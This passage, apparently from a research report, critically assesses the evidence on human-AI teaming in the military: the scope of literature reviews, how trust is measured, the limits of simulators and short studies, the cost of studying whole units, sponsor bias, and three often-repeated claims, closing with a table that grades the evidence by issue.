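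Much of this is still prediction. Rickli and colleagues rely heavily on papers from 2018 to 2021, including a NATO Defense College paper that warned that American technology might soon make it impossible for NATO forces to work together. Recent trials do not support such a drastic prediction. British, German and Dutch units helped assess prototypes with the American robot company in 2024, and Canadian and British operators used the same planning tools as Americans in the Air Force trial of September 2025.

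These trials were easier than a real coalition operation. Young and Winstead report that the 2024 experiment gave developers useful feedback, but they do not report how well the different countries' units worked together. The Air Force trial used unclassified networks, so it did not have to address who may see whose data, and its published scores did not compare mixed crews with crews from one country. A more demanding trial would have each country bring its own systems, rules and classified networks, and would replace some operators with operators from allied countries halfway through.

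## Where is the evidence thin, and why?

Researchers have published hundreds of experiments on people working with machines, but almost none followed trained military users for months as they worked with the kind of AI that armed forces now field. The evidence is therefore thinnest on experienced crews, machines that change over time, and whole units at war.

### Who took part, with what, and where?

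O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* summarises a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies found in searches up to May 2020. In each study, at least one person worked interdependently with a program that could at least propose an action and carry it out once the person approved. The reviewers would have accepted field studies, but none met their criteria. All 76 used simulations, and O'Neill describes the participants as ad hoc student teams whose mistakes had limited consequences.

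*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 studies published between 2015 and August 2025. The two collections may overlap, so adding their totals could overstate the amount of research.

| | O’Neill | Kargarnovin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 76 | 104 |
| Participants | Student teams formed for the experiment | No count by occupation; 65 studies were American |
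| Military content | 57 studies with a military or emergency theme | 12 studies on aviation or defence |
| Machines | Software only; in some studies a person secretly played its part | Software and physical robots; 37 studies appeared before 2023 |
| Setting | Laboratory simulations | Laboratory, simulation and field, with no count of each |
| Team size | 45 studies paired one person with one program | No count |
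| Duration | Short; almost no long-term studies | No count, but a call for more long-term studies |

Although 57 of the older studies had a military or emergency theme, they were not research on soldiers. A student who misidentifies a tank on a screen lacks a soldier's training and a soldier's reasons to fear being wrong.

Neither review reports how many study participants were serving personnel. The studies that used military participants were small or brief, such as the aircraft-recognition task for 236 West Point cadets, who were still in training, and the two-week robotic-vehicle trial with 13 soldiers.

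Kargarnovin and colleagues believe that research has moved since 2020 from controlled demonstrations toward applied, higher-stakes work. They base this partly on a map of keywords that appear together in the papers they retrieved. The map shows what researchers write about, but a paper with the keywords "trust" and "healthcare" may still report an experiment on students.

The systematic review did not rate the quality of individual studies. The reviewers chose this method partly because such reviews assess quality, but then judged the studies too varied for a single scoring method. That difficulty is reasonable, but without ratings, the count of 15 studies mainly about trust does not show how many are sound.

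In *Give us a hand, mate!*, Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) summarise other defence research, both completed and continuing, in Britain and the United States. They conclude that machines are not yet team members whom someone could ask for help, and that people and machines mostly carry out separate functions in predictable conditions. As specialists, they know about work that a database search might miss, but an expert summary is more likely to be selective than a systematic search.

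In 2022, the National Academies set research objectives for questions that were still open, including how trust changes over time, how networks of teams cope with several AI systems, and how design affects the skills people retain. They gave the most accessible and foundational objectives one to five years, a period that ends in 2027, and the more advanced ones longer. They said they could not fully rank the objectives because all were important, so the list gives a research manager with a limited budget little help in deciding what to study first.

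### What the weaknesses rule out

According to Konaev and colleagues, much of what researchers know about trust in machines comes from research on automation and older expert systems that follow set rules. Once an operator learns where such a system fails, that knowledge stays accurate. With a system that learns, or that its supplier updates, the knowledge can become outdated. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments in which an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team perform worse, because users' expectations no longer matched the AI's behaviour.

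Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 cases, all at night. An operator who has learned this checks only the night cases and corrects 16 of the errors, so the team is right in 96 cases. An update cuts the errors to 15, but 10 of them now occur in daylight. If the operator still checks only the night cases and corrects four of the five errors there, the team is right in 89 cases. A study of a fixed machine could not have revealed that an update that improved the machine would make the team less accurate.

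It is also hard to know how newer systems will affect trust. Konaev and colleagues suggest that greater sophistication could make people trust machines too much, or that people could refuse to trust what they do not understand. Experiments in which a hidden person plays the machine show how people treat a capable partner, but they cannot settle which will happen, because the hidden person may not make the mistakes that real software would.

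#### Short sessions

O'Neill points out that all the usual measures, including trust, workload and performance, can change over time, but that researchers almost never study those changes. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) makes the same criticism of research on how teams adapt.

The few results on change over time suggest that it matters. In one experiment that Kargarnovin and colleagues describe, trust fell quickly when an AI became less accurate and recovered only partly when its accuracy returned. In simulated rescue missions, participants used a machine's autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it.

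Neither result shows how a crew would behave after six months. Trust might recover fully after two weeks without another failure, or new crew members might pick up their predecessors' distrust without having seen the failure. Krause's warning that one serious failure could set back adoption for years is therefore still a prediction.

#### Pairs and simulators

Only seven of O'Neill's 76 studies used more than one autonomous program, and only one combined several programs with several people. A team of one person and one machine has only one relationship between them. Four soldiers who share four robots may have 16 such relationships, plus six among themselves, and two soldiers can give the same robot conflicting orders.

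Adding one person can change the result. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that people felt less emotional trust in an AI newcomer than in a human one, though they considered both about equally competent. The difference was largest in pairs, and trust became steadier when a third teammate joined.

Other research does involve many machines. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant monitored four software agents searching for targets. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* reviews 55 articles on people who work with swarms of robots. Such work helps show how many machines one person can supervise, but an experiment with one supervisor cannot show how a platoon would share them.

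O'Neill and colleagues also left out physical robots, because people may react differently to a machine they can see and touch. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to how a rifleman would behave beside an armed robotic vehicle.

Much of the older evidence comes from two simulators. One imitates the ground station of a Predator drone, with three crew positions, and appeared in 18 of the 76 studies. The other simulates reconnaissance with uncrewed vehicles and appeared in 15. Sharing a simulator makes experiments easier to compare, but findings peculiar to that simulator can look like general facts about teams.

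The evidence that all-human teams outperform mixed ones may be thin. O'Neill and colleagues found that all-human teams almost always did better, but at least two of the four studies they cite as examples used the Predator simulator. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research relevant to ships, repeats that mixed teams coordinate less well and cites the same source three times in a few sentences. Newer results are less uniform. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that some mixed teams have matched or beaten all-human ones on objective measures, even when their human members felt less united.

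O'Neill also found that more autonomous programs tend to produce better results. But in 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy, the more autonomous program also did more of the work, so people may have done better simply because they had more help.

#### Trust scores that do not add up

Vaccaro and colleagues began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, from which they pooled 370 performance results. They could pool the results because each experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the combination on the same task.

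Comparing results in standard deviations does not make most studies of trust comparable. It can put a five-point questionnaire and a seven-point one on a common scale, but it cannot make an opinion equivalent to an action. Suppose a new display raises questionnaire scores by half a standard deviation and reduces acceptance of the machine's advice by the same amount. The average effect on "trust" is zero, although the display changed both what people said and what they did.

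Reported trust can be a poor guide to how people use AI in practice. West Point cadets and members of the public reported almost equal trust in AI, but the public followed its wrong advice more than twice as often. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar problem in research on coordination, which researchers measured in so many ways that results with the same name may describe different things.

Researchers could reduce the problem by adding one common measure to every study, such as how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. They could still use their own questionnaires.

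### Why the gaps persist

The evidence is thin partly because technology has advanced faster than research on the people who use it. Konaev and colleagues add that trust is abstract and difficult to measure, so defence research tends to favour engineering goals such as reliability and security. For example, it is easier to show a sponsor that a sensor works in rain than that a crew relies on it sensibly.

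Cost is a serious obstacle to studying units because studies need many teams. Researchers need about 64 teams with the new equipment and 64 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation at the usual statistical threshold. That improvement is a little less than the average gain over people working alone in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues.

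An experiment with 128 teams needs 128 people if each team includes one person, but 2,304 if each team is an 18-soldier platoon. Each platoon counts as only one test because its soldiers affect one another. The US Army planned to equip two platoons. It could save money by having each platoon carry out missions both with and without robots, but soldiers may use tactics in the second mission that they learned in the first.

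Ethics limits research on combat stress. Scientists can impose deadlines, noise and modest financial losses, but they cannot put volunteers in mortal danger to see whether they still check a target list. Exercises can add fatigue and a thinking opponent, but not the fear of death. Observers can record that fear only in war, when commanders decide which units get the machines and researchers cannot randomly assign them. If commanders give the best robots to the best brigade, the brigade's success will make the robots look more effective than they are.

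Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because an enemy who learned that recognition software missed vehicles under a certain kind of netting would use that netting. But secrecy can also spare a ministry embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. A force could give the full records to independent researchers with security clearances and let them publish the team's results without describing the machine's weak points. This would not satisfy everyone, but it would give outsiders better evidence than a press release.

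Sponsors also report many of the trials themselves. The US Air Force paid for its planning tools and judged the plans they produced, and manufacturers describe their own successful flights. Even an honest sponsor can mislead by choosing which results to report after seeing them. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and the machine has no effect on any of them, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance. Sponsors could avoid this by publishing their choice of main measure before the trial and reporting the result whatever it is.

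Finally, the machines change before studies of them are published. Patel and colleagues presented their work at a congress in London in 2023 and published it in a journal in September 2025. Kargarnovin and colleagues ended their literature search in August 2025 and published nine months later. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models, a unit could have changed its software several times during either delay.

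Some findings should still hold after the AI model studied is replaced, but researchers need a theory to tell which. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues write in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that no theory of human-agent teams yet matches those for human teams. O'Neill calls the choice of what to measure haphazard. Without a theory, it is only an educated guess that a result about one chatbot's accuracy will soon be out of date, while a result about how people check lists when they are tired may last for years.

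### Three repeated claims

#### Amateurs with computers beat chess masters

In their 2021 review, Lyons and colleagues say that human-machine teams may outperform people or machines alone. Their "classic example" is of novices who teamed up with an intelligent program and beat chess masters. In the UK Ministry of Defence's fuller 2018 account, the losing grandmasters also had strong computers.

The story comes from a single tournament in 2005, and the missing detail is that people with computers were competing against other people with computers. The result shows that some teams use machines better than others, but not that a team beats a machine. The pooled experiments are much stronger evidence, and on average they found the opposite of what the story is supposed to prove.

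The narrower lesson has somewhat better support. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a 2021 radiology study that tested "Kasparov's law", named after the former world chess champion who made the story famous. They conclude from it that a good procedure for combining judgements can turn fairly weak individuals into a strong team.

#### People are bad at overseeing AI

The National Academies based this claim on decades of research, most of which predates modern AI. Lyons and colleagues put the claim more cautiously, saying that automation often complicates the work of the people who monitor it.

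There is good evidence for the careful version of the claim, including the simulator study in which experienced pilots missed more of the automation's failures. It is reasonable to extend the claim to AI, since a person watching a language model can also get bored. But this is still an inference, and better displays or different tasks might change the result.

By 2026 the claim had become stronger. Kargarnovin and colleagues write in their introduction that people in military applications "have struggled to work with AI", and give the same two causes as the National Academies, people's mental limits and poor design. They cite no source for that sentence. If they took it from the National Academies, they have turned a warning based largely on older automation into a report of what happened with military AI. Minab may yet provide evidence of such struggles, but only if the Pentagon publishes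 its investigation.

#### Robot convoys put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk

Konaev and colleagues cite this figure from a 2020 RAND study of Army supply convoys. The study compares current practice with a convoy in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. They correctly call the figure an estimate, but a reader could still mistake it for a forecast of lives saved.

The figure describes how many soldiers would be exposed to danger, not how many would be hurt. If each remaining soldier were about 59 per cent more likely to be hurt, expected casualties would be unchanged. An enemy might concentrate on the only truck with people in it, and Konaev and colleagues note that its crew would have more sensing and deciding to do. The estimate is a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a convoy under attack.

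### The evidence issue by issue

Writing directly about weapons can also lack data. Chen and colleagues criticise Warren and Hillas's 2020 analysis of lethal autonomous weapons and military teaming for having no empirical validation.

In the table, "field" means evidence from operations or realistic exercises, "experimental" means controlled comparisons, "case-based" means individual events, and "argued" means reasoning, law or expert judgement. The grades describe the kind of evidence, not its quality, so a careful experiment can be worth more than an exaggerated field report.

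| Issue | Main evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "team" | Argued | Surveys show which machines people call teammates, but not which definition an army should adopt |
| Trust | Experimental and case-based | Experiments measured how often people follow bad advice, and the Patriot shootings show what it can cost; neither followed trust over months |
| Performance | Experimental | Hundreds of laboratory results compare teams with their members, but the US Air Force has published no score for people using its planning tools |
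| Stress and overload | Experimental for mild pressure, argued for combat | Laboratory participants faced deadlines and financial losses, not danger |
| Jamming and terrain | Field | Ukraine provides extensive experience, though much of it comes from participants and involves remotely controlled machines |
| Accountability | Case-based and argued | Kunduz shows how an inquiry can end without criminal charges, while the full record of Minab remains unpublished |
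| Testing and assurance | Argued | The statistics are sound, but the British ministry has not said how many systems its rules have stopped |
| Training | Field | American soldiers learned to run robots in two weeks, but the published account includes no comparison group or later test of their skills |
| Work with allies | Argued | Allied troops have taken part in trials, but the published results do not compare mixed crews with national ones |
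| Escalation | Argued | The reviews rely mainly on imagined incidents |
| Speed of adoption | Case-based | One delayed software transfer shows that the Pentagon can be slow, but not that it lost an advantage as a result |
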